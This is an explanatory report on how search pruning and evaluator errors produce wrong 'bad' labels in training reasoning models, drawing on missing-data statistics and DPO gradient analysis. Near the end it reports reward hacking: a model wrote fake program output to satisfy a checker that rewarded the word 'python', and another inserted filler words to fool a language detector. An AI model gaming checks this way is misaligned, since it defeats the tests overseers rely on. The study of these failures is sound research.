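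A control experiment on a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues replaced the rule with random stops at the same rate. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, was 42.4%, against 46.3% with the real rule and 45.3% for ordinary training without early stopping. Where the rollouts stop therefore appears to matter. Each score averages 32 attempts, but AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the 3.9-point gap between the rule and random stopping amounts to about one question. The control also doesn't test the 2.7% figure, which comes from the smaller model.

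False stops are probably more common for some kinds of reasoning than others. Li and colleagues note that the rule may stop correct steps where the policy is uncertain, and that it is slow to detect when the policy is confident and wrong. If a policy rarely opens a multiplication problem with "48 ÷ 4 = 12", that shortcut produces large gaps and is more likely to be stopped than a familiar mistake. They also acknowledge that false stops bias the training objective, which belongs in the discussion of what wrong labels teach a model.

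### Searches that lose every good branch

ESPO stops about a quarter of its rollouts. A beam search can prune far more, often after only a line or two of reasoning, so its labels may be less accurate. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) examined a search that generated 64 candidates at each step and kept eight. The policies were 7-billion-parameter Mistral and DeepSeekMath models, and the evaluator was a value model.

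Yu and colleagues judged whether each candidate was worth keeping by running rollouts from it, four on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. They called a candidate valid if at least one of its rollouts reached the right answer. They then classified each failed search by its cause. Either the policy had generated no valid candidate at some step, or it had generated valid candidates and the evaluator had selected none of them. The evaluator's selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems.

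These percentages are shares of failed searches, so they are not false rejection rates, label error rates or miss rates. They also leave out every valid branch that the search pruned while keeping another valid one. Some of that pruning is unavoidable because the search keeps only eight branches. If 40 of the 64 candidates were valid, even a perfect evaluator would have to prune 32 valid ones, and 57% of the 56 pruned branches would be false rejections. Pruning valid branches may be common when the policy is already good at the problems. In the trees of Singh and colleagues, described earlier, the solution built from the lowest-rated steps was right in at least 68% of cases.

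The test for validity is also easy to pass, which can make the evaluator look worse than it is on hard problems. Suppose that all 64 candidates have a step value of just 1%. With 16 rollouts each, at least one of the 1,024 rollouts will almost certainly succeed, so the step counts as having a valid candidate. The eight candidates that the search keeps have 128 rollouts between them, and the chance that all of these fail is $0.99^{128}$, or 28%. The step would then count as a selection failure, even though the candidates were equally good and no evaluator could have chosen better. Chance may therefore account for some of the 77% to 89%.

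Luck can't explain the results of the two remedies, however. In the first, Yu and colleagues drew candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of taking the top eight. The higher the "temperature" setting, the less the scores counted. At the highest setting, 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0, so the choice is close to uniform. Yet the search kept at least one valid candidate more often than it did with the evaluator's top eight. The gain was 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH, and 11.2 on MATH problems at a difficulty level the models had not seen in training.

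Nearly random selection was thus better than the evaluator at keeping at least one good branch. The evaluator's scores could still have been right on average. The eight highest-scoring candidates may be close variants that share a flaw, in which case selecting them discards every good branch. A random draw tends to include more varied candidates.

The second remedy was to complete each candidate once and have the same value model score the finished solution. Yu and colleagues combined this score with the one for the unfinished branch, using different weights. The gains were largest when they used only the finished solution's score: 1.8 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH, and 6.0 and 2.5 on the two unseen difficulty levels. Weighting the two scores equally lowered the result on MATH by 0.8 points. So the score for one finished continuation was more useful than the score for the branch itself. These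 gains are all in the share of selection steps that kept a valid candidate, and a search that improves on this measure does not necessarily solve more problems.

Yu and colleagues compared the search with independent attempts at the same problem, allowing both the same number of finished solutions and counting a problem as solved if any solution was right. With one solution each, the search was ahead at all five difficulty levels of MATH. With 32, it was behind at all five, and the gap grew with difficulty, from 3.1 points on the easiest problems to 23.9 on the hardest. When the models had seen no problems of the hardest level in training, the gap there was 32.8 points. With a process reward model in place of the value model, the gap was wider, at 11.6 points on the easiest level and around 40 on the three hardest. Within the failed searches, the evaluator most often pruned the valid candidates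 when there were few of them.

The two rates therefore tend to be worst on different problems. Wrong "bad" labels are most common on easy problems, where many pruned branches would have succeeded. Lost searches are concentrated on hard problems, where a false rejection may remove the only good branch. Most "bad" labels on hard problems are still right, because most branches are bad.

### Why early verdicts are less reliable

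Most pruning happens before a solution is finished, when an evaluator has the least information. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports the correlation between the evaluator's score and the correctness of the final answer for one pair of models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching process reward model, on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end.

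Estimating a false rejection rate from a correlation requires a model, and a simple one gives a sense of scale. In this model, half of all branches would succeed, the scores of good and bad branches follow two normal curves of equal width, and the search prunes the lower-scoring half. About 28% of the pruned branches would have succeeded if the correlation is 0.5, and about 35% if it is 0.37, compared with 50% under random pruning. The miss rate equals the label error rate here because half of the branches are good and the search prunes half.

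Cinquin and colleagues attribute the decline to the reward model, which they think assigns credit poorly to intermediate steps. They may be right, but some decline is inevitable, because ten steps from the end the same branch might lead to a right or a wrong answer, depending on what the policy writes next. Even an evaluator with exact step values could not predict the result of every attempt. Working out how much of the decline comes from the reward model would require comparing the figures with the best that such an evaluator could achieve.

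The scores were also less reliable on problem sets outside the reward model's training data, with a lower correlation than on GSM8K and MATH, which the training data included. About 30 steps from the end, the difference disappeared because both correlations were low.

A reward model can reject correct solutions even when they are finished. Cinquin and colleagues sampled eight complete solutions per problem. At least one was correct for 79.8% of problems, but choosing the solution by the reward model's score for its last step gave an accuracy of 72.7%. This method therefore chose a wrong solution for about 9% of the problems that had a correct one among the eight. A majority vote over the eight answers, which needs no evaluator, reached 71.4%. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search with the same reward model did about as well as choosing from eight finished solutions (71.9% and 71.2%), but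 used more computation.

### Rejections inside a single chain of thought

Recent reasoning models do much of their searching without an outside program. They try an idea, reject it and try another in one long text, so the same model is both policy and evaluator. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a model rejects an idea that would still have worked. A language model labels each step with an operation, such as deriving a result, making an assumption or closing a branch. A program then rebuilds the tree of ideas and checks whether a correct solution was still reachable from each point. The puzzles are logic grids (ZebraLogic), the Game of 24 and planning problems (PlanBench), which have a finite number of possibilities, so this check is exact.

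Of 11,718 reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B, 30% contained at least one false rejection. The share was 11% in the Game of 24, 20% on the logic grids and 52% on the planning problems. A long trace has more chances to contain a false rejection, so 52% of traces is compatible with a low error rate per rejection.

In some cases, the model returned to a branch it had closed and worked on it again. The branch turned out to be viable in 9% of these cases on the logic grids and 22% in the Game of 24. These figures are closer to a label error rate, but the model chose which branches to revisit, so the cases are also a selected sample and can't be treated as representative of all the branches it closed.

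The model seldom corrected a false rejection. It returned to the rejected branch about a fifth of the time on the logic grids and in the Game of 24, and 1.5% of the time on the planning problems. It returned much more often to branches it had left without rejecting. After a false rejection, the model typically spent 37.5% of the trace's tokens elsewhere before it revisited the branch or the trace ended. But it usually found another way to the right answer, so traces with a false rejection were no more likely to end in a wrong answer than traces of similar length on the same task, and a developer who looked only at final answers would miss these errors.

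According to Li and colleagues, the number of false rejections per step fell by about half between the 1.7-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of the model. A further fall at 32 billion parameters was too small to distinguish from chance. These counts depend on how well the first language model sorts the steps. Human annotators checked 11 steps that the method had flagged as false rejections or false verdicts, and agreed with eight of the flags.

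### When the branches all end alike

A high survival rate for good branches can be as misleading as a low label error rate. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin created branches by slightly perturbing the model's internal state during this computation. A probe, a small classifier trained to read that state, scored the branches, and at most eight continued at each stage. On nine tasks not used to train the probe, the branch with the best final answer survived 96 of 99 pruning decisions.

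That looks like a miss rate of 3%, but the branches differed little in reward. Across the experiment's 48 tasks, 92.8% of new branches ended with the same reward as the branch they came from. In 35 of the tasks, every branch had the same reward, so any pruning would have kept a best one. Kirin estimates that only about five tasks could reveal a difference between the probe and random pruning, and concludes that the experiment cannot show whether the probe helps.

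Such tasks are a worse problem for the labels than for the search. If all the branches of a task succeed, the search loses nothing by pruning most of them. But every pruned branch is then a false rejection, so the label error rate for that task is 100%.

A second experiment used more varied branches. Kirin had the model write six complete answers to each of 180 harder logic questions, then simulated pruning on them. The probe kept the two answers that looked best after 80 tokens and chose between them once they were complete. The chosen answer was right for 45.6% of questions, better than 95% of random prunings with the same budget (43.9%). At least one of the six answers was right for 83.3% of questions, so the procedure lost a right answer on more than a third of the questions, either in the early pruning or in the final choice. Because all six answers were completed, the data include the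 outcome of every pruned answer, which is necessary for a two-by-two table and which few search experiments collect.

### What counts as "would have reached the right answer"

All of these figures depend on how a false rejection is defined, and the choice of definition can change the result several times over. Suppose each pruned branch has a step value of 5%. If one rollout per branch decides whether it was a false rejection, the label error rate will be about 5%. If a branch counts as valid when any of four rollouts succeeds, the rate will be 19%, and with 16 rollouts it will be 56%. If a branch counts as viable whenever a correct solution exists somewhere below it, as for Phua and colleagues and in ARBOR, all of these branches may be false rejections. For training, the average step value of the pruned branches is the most useful of these measures because it doesn't rise with the number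 of rollouts.

Whether a solution exists doesn't depend on the policy, but the other measures do, so a rate measured before a round of training may be out of date afterward. Even the length limit can affect the rate. When Kirin rechecked 2,400 answers to grade-school mathematics problems, 747 that the original procedure had labeled wrong were right. Many had been labeled wrong because a 224-token limit cut them off before they were finished.

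A right answer can also follow from wrong reasoning. In the ARBOR traces, 15% of the correct answers to the logic grids and 13% of the correct plans depended on at least one step that the earlier results did not permit. In the Game of 24, where a correct answer is a formula that equals 24, the figure was 1%. This is most likely when a question has few possible answers. The logic questions in Kirin's experiments offer three options, "true", "false" and "unknown". A policy that guessed at random after a nonsensical branch would be right a third of the time, and 16 rollouts would almost certainly include a correct guess. A test that requires only one success would then count that branch as a false rejection.

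## Can the missing outcomes be inferred from what the search recorded?

Letting pruned branches finish takes more computation, so a developer would rather use what the search has already produced. A full log contains the text of every branch, the evaluator's scores, and the final answers of the branches that survived. Whether a statistician can infer the missing outcomes from this log depends on why they are missing.

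### Three ways for an outcome to be missing

The usual classification of missing data goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which examines when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. As before, $Y^*$ is the outcome a branch would have if the search followed it, and $D$ is 1 if the search did follow it. $X$ is everything the log records about the branch.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if $D$ is independent of both $X$ and $Y^*$. This would happen if a server crash wiped out half of the branches regardless of their content. The surviving branches would still be a fair sample of the tree.

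Outcomes are *missing at random* (MAR) if

$$D \perp Y^* \mid X,$$

which means that among branches with the same record, those that went ahead were no more likely to succeed than those that stopped. Suppose the server runs out of memory and loses mostly long branches. If long branches fail more often, the survivors look better than the tree as a whole. But if the log gives each branch's length, and only luck separates lost from surviving branches of the same length, the analyst can compare long with long and short with short.

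All other cases are *missing not at random* (MNAR), meaning that the gap depends on the outcome itself or on some unrecorded cause of it. A pipeline that deletes every solution with a wrong answer creates such gaps if its log doesn't distinguish deleted solutions from unfinished ones. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends looking for more data on the causes of the gaps, or running what-if analyses to see how much the results change under different assumptions.

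Writers don't always use these terms the same way. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's paper doesn't mention MCAR, and that later writers have used MAR in two senses, one covering only the gaps that actually occurred and the other covering all the gaps that could have occurred. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, use the second, stronger sense. They also stress that MAR and MNAR have meaning only relative to a particular set of variables. In the memory example, outcomes are MAR if the analyst has the branch lengths and MNAR if the analyst has lost them.

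MAR alone is not enough. The analyst also needs *overlap*:

$$P(D = 1 \mid X = x) > 0 \quad \text{for every record } x \text{ that occurs.}$$

In words, every kind of branch must have some chance of going ahead. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, ask for slightly more, namely that this chance never falls below some fixed positive number. When MAR and overlap both hold,

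$$P(Y^* = 1 \mid X = x) = P(Y^* = 1 \mid X = x,\, D = 1),$$

and the analyst can estimate the right-hand side directly from the log. MAR makes followed branches a fair guide to pruned branches with the same record, and overlap guarantees that such followed branches exist. A standard correction, inverse probability weighting, depends on both. If the search follows one in five branches of some kind, each followed branch counts five times, once for itself and four times for those that stopped. If the search follows none of them, there is no branch to carry the weight.

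### A judge, a scorecard and an evaluator

A judge deciding on bail may notice that the defendant's family has come to the hearing, or that the defendant seems confused about the date, and the court file may mention neither. If such details influence the judge and also predict who will come to court, then released and detained defendants with identical files differ in how likely they are to come to court, and the outcomes are MNAR. An analyst can assume that the file is complete, but according to Ulichney and Coston, the data can't directly test this assumption, although they can partly test overlap.

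Another example is a lender that applies a scorecard to the application form and approves everyone above a fixed cut-off. Nothing off the form influences the decision, so the outcomes are MAR given the form. (If a loan officer can overrule the scorecard after meeting the applicant, the lender's data have the same problem as the judge's.) But applicants below the cut-off never get a loan, so there is no overlap. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) describes this combination for decision algorithms in general. If an algorithm uses only observable inputs, its decisions are independent of the potential outcomes given those inputs, but for some inputs one of the decisions may have zero probability.

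A search evaluator with a fixed cut-off is in the same position as the scorecard. It reads the problem and the branch, which are both text that a developer can store. If the developer logs the text, the score and the cut-off, those records determine $D$. Two branches with the same record are either both followed or both pruned, so the outcome has no further influence on which branches are followed. Pruning then counts as MAR, but overlap fails for the same reason.

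A branch's text also has an advantage over a court file, which barely describes the parts of a defendant's life that affect whether they appear in court. The branch's step value depends only on its text and the policy, because the only other influence on an ordinary language model's rollout is random sampling.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections can fail even when no information is hidden. These corrections require every case to have some chance of getting a label, but the cases that experts find easiest to reject never get one. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If none of them is released, a model trained on released defendants can only extrapolate to them.

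De-Arteaga and her co-authors tested this with 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which cases to investigate. They altered the data so that only referrals with a predicted chance of investigation above 90% could be investigated, and set the outcome of all other referrals to "no removal from the home". A model trained on the investigated cases didn't generalize to the rest, and tests on the investigated cases alone did not reveal the problem. In the unaltered data, the model agreed with the workers by giving low risk scores to the calls they confidently rejected, but no outcomes existed to show whether both were right.

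The same uncertainty affects a search log. Suppose the cut-off is 5 out of 10, and followed branches succeed 40% of the time at a score of 6, 60% at 8, and 80% at 10. A straight line through these points reaches 20% at a score of 4 and zero at 2. But low scores may go to both real mistakes and sound steps that look odd, such as the division shortcut, so the success rate at a score of 2 might be 30%. A curve that passes through the same three points and reaches 30% at 2 fits the log as well as the straight line does, and even a million more branches above the cut-off wouldn't help to choose between them.

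The log is more informative about branches near the cut-off. Economists who study rules with a sharp threshold compare cases just above it with cases just below. Even this comparison relies on extrapolation toward the cut-off, according to *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019). In a search, branches that barely passed can indicate how those that barely failed would have done, provided success changes smoothly with the score. They are little help in judging a shortcut that scored 2, far below the cut-off. The method also requires finely graded scores, because an evaluator that outputs only "likely" or "impossible" places few branches near the cut-off.

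### Is pruning "missing not at random"?

*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the situation differently. In its setup, a predictor that uses little compute scores possible computations, such as prompts, reasoning steps or tool calls. A "gate" lets a model that uses more compute run those that score above a threshold, and the predictor is retrained on the results. Wang and colleagues call the predictor's labels missing not at random because its estimate of an outcome determines whether anyone observes that outcome.

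But the search decides using an estimate of the outcome, which the predictor computes from the candidate and earlier results, and the system can store all of these. Among candidates with the same stored estimate, threshold and chance of selection, the decision doesn't depend on how each would have turned out. The labels are therefore missing at random (MAR) given that record.

Wang and colleagues support their description with a formula,

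$$p_{\text{train}}(i) \propto p_{\text{cand}}(i)\, e(i),$$

where $p_{\text{cand}}(i)$ is the share of candidate $i$ in the pool and $e(i)$ is its chance of being run. The formula shows that the training data differ from the pool whenever $e(i)$ varies. That rules out MCAR, but it is equally true under MAR. Their proposed correction even presupposes MAR. They weight each observed result by $1/e(i)$, which removes the bias only if the outcome has no further influence on whether the candidate runs.

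With a poorer record, however, the outcomes can be missing not at random (MNAR). Suppose the log has lost the scores, and the analyst describes each branch only by its first operation. The search proposed 100 openings that use division and followed the 20 that the evaluator scored highest, of which 15 reached the right answer. Applying the same 75% to the other 80 would give 60 false rejections. That is too many if the scores carried any information, because the search followed the most promising openings. The outcomes are MNAR because the missing score affected which openings were followed and also predicts which would succeed. Restoring the scores makes the outcomes missing at random (MAR) again, but the 80 pruned openings then have no followed openings with the same scores to be compared with, so the two groups only seem to overlap when the score is left out.

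Losing the scores does less damage if the full text was saved, because the text contains everything the evaluator read. An evaluator that samples its ratings, as GPT-4 did in the Game of 24, may pass a text one time and reject it another. This gives some overlap conditional on the text, but not for branches the evaluator would reject every time. However, hardly any two branches share their full text, so the analyst has to group them by features, and the bias can return if the grouping omits a feature the evaluator used.

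Recording more features makes the MAR assumption more plausible but overlap harder to satisfy, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) warn in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. An extra variable can even break MAR, as Mathur and colleagues found in a Stockholm study of changes in sexual identity. Their results indicated that analysts should leave out income, and including it pulled the estimated effects toward zero. Extra variables cannot break MAR if the search log contains the score and the cut-off, because those two alone determine $D$.

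Some evaluators read a model's internal state. In an ordinary language model, anyone with the text and the weights can recompute that state, even if the log omits it. In Kirin's experiment with a looped model, however, random perturbations of the state created the branches, so two branches could share the same text so far and still differ in ways that affected both the probe's score and the final answer. If the log omits those states and the scores based on them, the missing outcomes are MNAR in the same way as when a judge scores the branches.

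If the only fault is a lack of overlap, the log is reliable for the kinds of branches that the search sometimes followed, and the analyst knows exactly which kinds those are. If relevant information is hidden, even the estimates for well-covered kinds of branches may be wrong, and the analyst can't tell from the log by how much.

Whatever the term, Wang and colleagues are right about the main danger: a candidate with a low score never runs, so no result ever corrects the score. They are also right that a higher sampling temperature doesn't solve this. Their gate chooses candidate $i$, which has the score $\hat{u}(i)$, with probability

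$$\pi(i) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \hat{u}(i)\big) \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{u}(i) \ge \kappa\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the score reaches the cut-off $\kappa$ and 0 otherwise. Raising the temperature lowers $\beta$ and makes the choice among the admitted candidates more even. In the multiplication example, the three opening steps scored 9, 3 and 2. With a cut-off of 2.5 and $\beta = 1$, the step "48 × 20 = 960" has a 99.8% chance of selection. As $\beta$ approaches zero, its chance falls towards 50%, and the chance of the step that scored 3, which contains a mistake, rises towards 50%. The sound shortcut has no chance of selection at any temperature because its score of 2 is below the cut-off.

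Temperature creates overlap when the search has no cut-off, as in the score-weighted random draws that Yu and colleagues tried. A search with a cut-off needs another way to continue some low-scoring branches, such as audit rollouts at a known rate.

### When siblings compete

Many searches keep the best $n$ siblings instead of using a fixed cut-off. Wang and colleagues note that for a single batch this is equivalent to a threshold, unless candidates have tied values. But the threshold changes from batch to batch because it lies at the $n$-th best score, so whether a branch continues depends on its siblings' scores as well as its own.

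Suppose a search keeps the best two of five steps. On an easy problem the scores are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, so the step that scored 7 is pruned. On a hard problem they are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the step that scored 7 is kept. The steps that scored 7 and have known outcomes therefore come mostly from hard problems. If the policy is less likely to finish a hard problem even from a step that scored 7, using these outcomes to estimate those of the pruned steps with the same score will make the pruned steps look worse than they are. This bias is the opposite of the one in the division example.

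Dependence on siblings doesn't by itself make outcomes MNAR. Under Seaman and colleagues' broader definition, one case's missingness may depend on other cases, but only through their observed data. The log must therefore keep the number of places and the scores of the whole batch, including any pruned siblings that never entered a preference pair.

Competition can also create some overlap between surviving and discarded steps with the same score. Among equally difficult problems, a step with a score of 7 may survive or not depending on how good its rivals happened to be. Economists look for chance variation of this kind when they use instruments. But it doesn't help with a step that ranks last in every batch, because that step never survives.

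### What the log shows without further assumptions

For branches that never had a chance, it is still possible to calculate the range that the missing outcomes allow. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the method, which Manski introduced in 1989. Take a search with 1,000 branches, of which it followed 500, and suppose 300 of those reached the right answer. If $\gamma$ is the unknown success rate of the 500 pruned branches, the overall success rate is

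$$P(Y^* = 1) = 0.6 \times 0.5 + \gamma \times 0.5.$$

Since $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, the overall rate lies between 30% (if all 500 pruned branches would have failed) and 80% (if all would have succeeded). The range is 50 percentage points wide because half of the outcomes are missing, so a log of a million branches with the same proportions would give the same range.

Heavier pruning makes the range wider. The search that Yu and colleagues studied kept eight of 64 candidates at each step, so the range would be 87.5 points wide even if every kept candidate ran to an answer. Dominitz and Manski give an extreme example, a May 2024 election poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

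These ranges describe all branches together. For the pruned branches alone, the log is consistent with any value from 0% to 100%, and $\gamma$ equals their label error rate.

Marking every pruned branch as a failure sets $\gamma$ to zero and treats the lower limit of 30% as the true value. On hard problems the truth may be close to that limit, but nobody can confirm that from the log. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact conclusions that rest on unsupported assumptions. Assuming instead that the pruned branches are a random sample sets $\gamma$ to 0.6 and gives an equally exact 60%.

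A preference pair is a weaker claim than a failure label, since it means only that one step is better than another. But without rollouts from the dispreferred step, its value could be anything from 0 to 1. The log is therefore not enough to confirm the order of the pair, even if the preferred step succeeded every time the search followed it, because the other step might have done equally well.

Moderate assumptions can narrow the range of possible answers without reducing it to a single number. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in decisions such as bail and credit. It obtains a range when it places no restriction on how cases were selected, and a single answer when it assumes MAR and overlap. Dominitz and Manski recommend limiting how far the missing outcomes can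 differ from the observed ones. If pruned branches succeed no more often than followed ones, the overall success rate in the example lies between 30% and 60%. If their success rate is 20 to 50 percentage points lower, the overall rate lies between 35% and 50%.

Even the first assumption requires the evaluator to do no worse than chance on average, which is plausible for most evaluators, but a developer cannot establish it from the log. The second requires evidence from outside the log. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters could get such evidence from follow-up studies of people who did not respond. Similarly, a developer could follow some of the branches that the search pruned.

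## What does a wrong "bad" label teach the model?

A search log usually can't confirm which of two sibling steps is better, but DPO treats the order of every pair as a fact. What the policy learns from a pair depends on the true step values, $V(w)$ for the preferred step and $V(l)$ for the dispreferred one. If training moves a small amount of probability $\delta$ from $l$ to $w$, and the policy continues from both steps as before, its chance of solving the problem from that point changes by

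$$\delta\,\big(V(w) - V(l)\big).$$

In the 48 × 25 example, suppose the policy succeeds 95% of the time from "48 × 20 = 960", 95% from "48 ÷ 4 = 12", and 5% from the step that contains the mistake. A pair with 960 preferred to the mistake is in the right order, and moving 10 percentage points of probability from the mistake to 960 raises the success rate by 9 points. A pair with 960 preferred to the division is tied, so the same shift between those two steps leaves the success rate unchanged and only makes the policy write the shortcut less often. If the search had selected the mistake over the division, the pair would be reversed, and moving 10 percentage points from the division to the mistake would lower the success rate by 9 points.

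A wrong "bad" label doesn't always reverse the preference pair. When both solutions in a tree reach the right answer, as in most of the trees of Singh and colleagues, a "bad" label on one of them is wrong about the outcome, but the two solutions may be about equally good. If every branch either always succeeded or always failed, the share of reversed pairs could not exceed the label error rate, and would be far lower on easy problems.

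Ties can still harm the policy. Random orderings roughly cancel out over many similar pairs, but if the evaluator always ranks division second, the updates add up and the policy stops using a method that works. The policy's range of methods narrows somewhat even with perfect labels. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified model of reinforcement learning in which the correct method with the highest initial probability eventually replaces the other correct ones. Losing a method matters on later problems where it would have been more reliable.

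### Random errors weaken the lesson

Suppose the evaluator's errors are random. Let $w$ now stand for the truly better step of a pair, and let $e$ be the probability that the label has the two steps the wrong way round. Write $z$ for the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the log-ratios of $w$ and $l$. The number $\sigma(z)$ is the model's *implied preference*, the probability that DPO reads off the policy for $w$ being the better step. With a correct label the loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$, and its gradient is $-\sigma(-z)\nabla z$. With a reversed label the loss is $-\log \sigma(-z)$. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) gives a short proof that the reversal adds exactly $\nabla z$ to the gradient, for any differentiable policy. The expected gradient is therefore

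$$-\sigma(-z)\nabla z + e\,\nabla z.$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so $z = 0$ and $\sigma(-z) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The expression becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2e)\,\nabla z,$$

which is the clean gradient multiplied by $1 - 2e$. With 20% of pairs reversed, the policy gets 60% of the clean push, in the right direction. At 50% the push disappears, and above 50% it points the wrong way.

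The same sum shows where training would end. The expected loss is lowest where the expected gradient is zero, which requires $\sigma(-z) = e$, or an implied preference of $1 - e$. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove a more general version that allows for pairs whose true order is uncertain. With 20% of pairs reversed, the implied preference settles at 80%. At that point a correctly labeled pair has a weight of 0.2 in the gradient and a reversed pair 0.8, so four correct pairs balance one reversed pair. Liang and colleagues warn about this weighting because a wrong label gets more weight as the model gets better at predicting the true order.

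An implied preference of 80%, or $z = \log 4$, can require a very large change in what the policy writes. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting that Zhang and colleagues used, the odds of writing $w$ rather than $l$ would have to rise by a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million. Training normally stops long before that. The direction of the update therefore matters more than its strength, because even a weakened update can change the policy a lot if training continues.

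Random errors also increase the amount of data needed. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies a version of the DPO loss that corrects for a known rate of random reversals, $e$. For a simple class of policies, it proves an upper limit on the estimation error that is proportional to $1/(1-2e)$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. Keeping the same limit as with no reversals takes about 2.8 times as many pairs at a reversal rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

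Reinforcement learning has a close counterpart to the factor $1 - 2e$. Rad and colleagues consider a checker that accepts wrong answers at one rate (false positives) and rejects right answers at another (false negatives). The learning signal then depends on

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}.$$

Their analysis predicts that a policy improves if $J$ is above zero and gets worse if $J$ is below zero. When $J$ is above zero, noise changes how quickly the policy improves but not its final accuracy. In experiments on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, the model switched from improving to getting worse where $J$ crossed zero.

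The prediction about final accuracy is less certain. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final score when the training budget is fixed or a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. False negatives from real checkers can also do lasting damage. *TinyV* (2025) reports that removing some of them improved final performance as well as speed.

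### Errors that follow the method

An evaluator that underrates division shortcuts will do so every time, so its errors are *systematic*, meaning that they depend on what the step contains. For human preference data, *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) argues that a single error rate for all pairs is unrealistic and gives each pair its own. It predicts that rate partly from how improbable the text is under the model, on the grounds that unusual text is harder to judge. An unusual method in a search tree may also be harder to judge.

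Suppose 80% of the pairs in a dataset test a familiar method, with 5% reversed, and the other 20% test an unfamiliar method that the evaluator misjudges, with 80% reversed. Applying $1 - 2e$ to each group gives:

| | Share of pairs | Reversed | Push toward the better step at the start | Implied preference for the better step at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 80% | 5% | 90% of the clean push | 95% |
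| Unfamiliar method | 20% | 80% | 60% of the clean push, in the wrong direction | 20% |
| All pairs | 100% | 20% | 60% of the clean push | |

The bottom row is identical to the result for random errors at 20%, the low end of the 20–40% that Liang and colleagues cite for preference data in general. But the policy learns the familiar method almost as well as it would from clean data, while training teaches it not to use the unfamiliar method where that method works best. A developer who knows only the average would expect training to work as it does on clean data, only more slowly.

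The split would be this sharp only if the policy could adjust the two methods separately. Both depend on the same network weights, so training on one will also affect the other. The rates are also invented, and none of the search experiments described so far reports reversals by method. The closest measurement in Gupta and Joshi's review is of a verifier that judged answers without a reference. It rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, a difference that an average over all problems would not show.

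Systematic rejections can still be harmless. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal sums using a checker with planted errors. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the models dropped the mark and reached about the same accuracy as with a clean checker. The researchers then made the checker reject every correct answer written in English, so almost no correct answers earned a reward at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Training took longer in both cases, but accuracy recovered.

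The models could recover because the rejected feature had nothing to do with the arithmetic. A model loses nothing by giving up a formatting mark, or by giving up a method if another one solves the same problems equally well. But some problems may require the rejected method. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, training there can at best plateau, because the model receives no useful signal.

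A wrong preference pair can be worse than no signal. The reinforcement learning methods in these experiments compare several attempts at the same question, and if all of them get the same reward, none of them changes the policy. But a preference pair always has a winner, so when the evaluator prefers a flawed step to a sound one, DPO makes the sound step less likely and the flawed step more likely. A single pair then contains both a false negative and a false positive. False positives were the more dangerous error in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues. When their checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write fake program output and ended at 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% with a clean checker. That collapse required a checker that kept rewarding the trick during training, and a fixed set of pairs doesn't provide that feedback until the developer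 runs the search again.

### Damage to the policy, the evaluator and the test

A reversed label makes the policy less likely to produce a sound step, but the lost probability does not necessarily go to the preferred step. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two steps' log-ratios, so it stays the same if both fall by the same amount. Some of the probability that "48 ÷ 4 = 12" loses may go to steps outside the pair, so the formula at the start of this section simplifies the harm.

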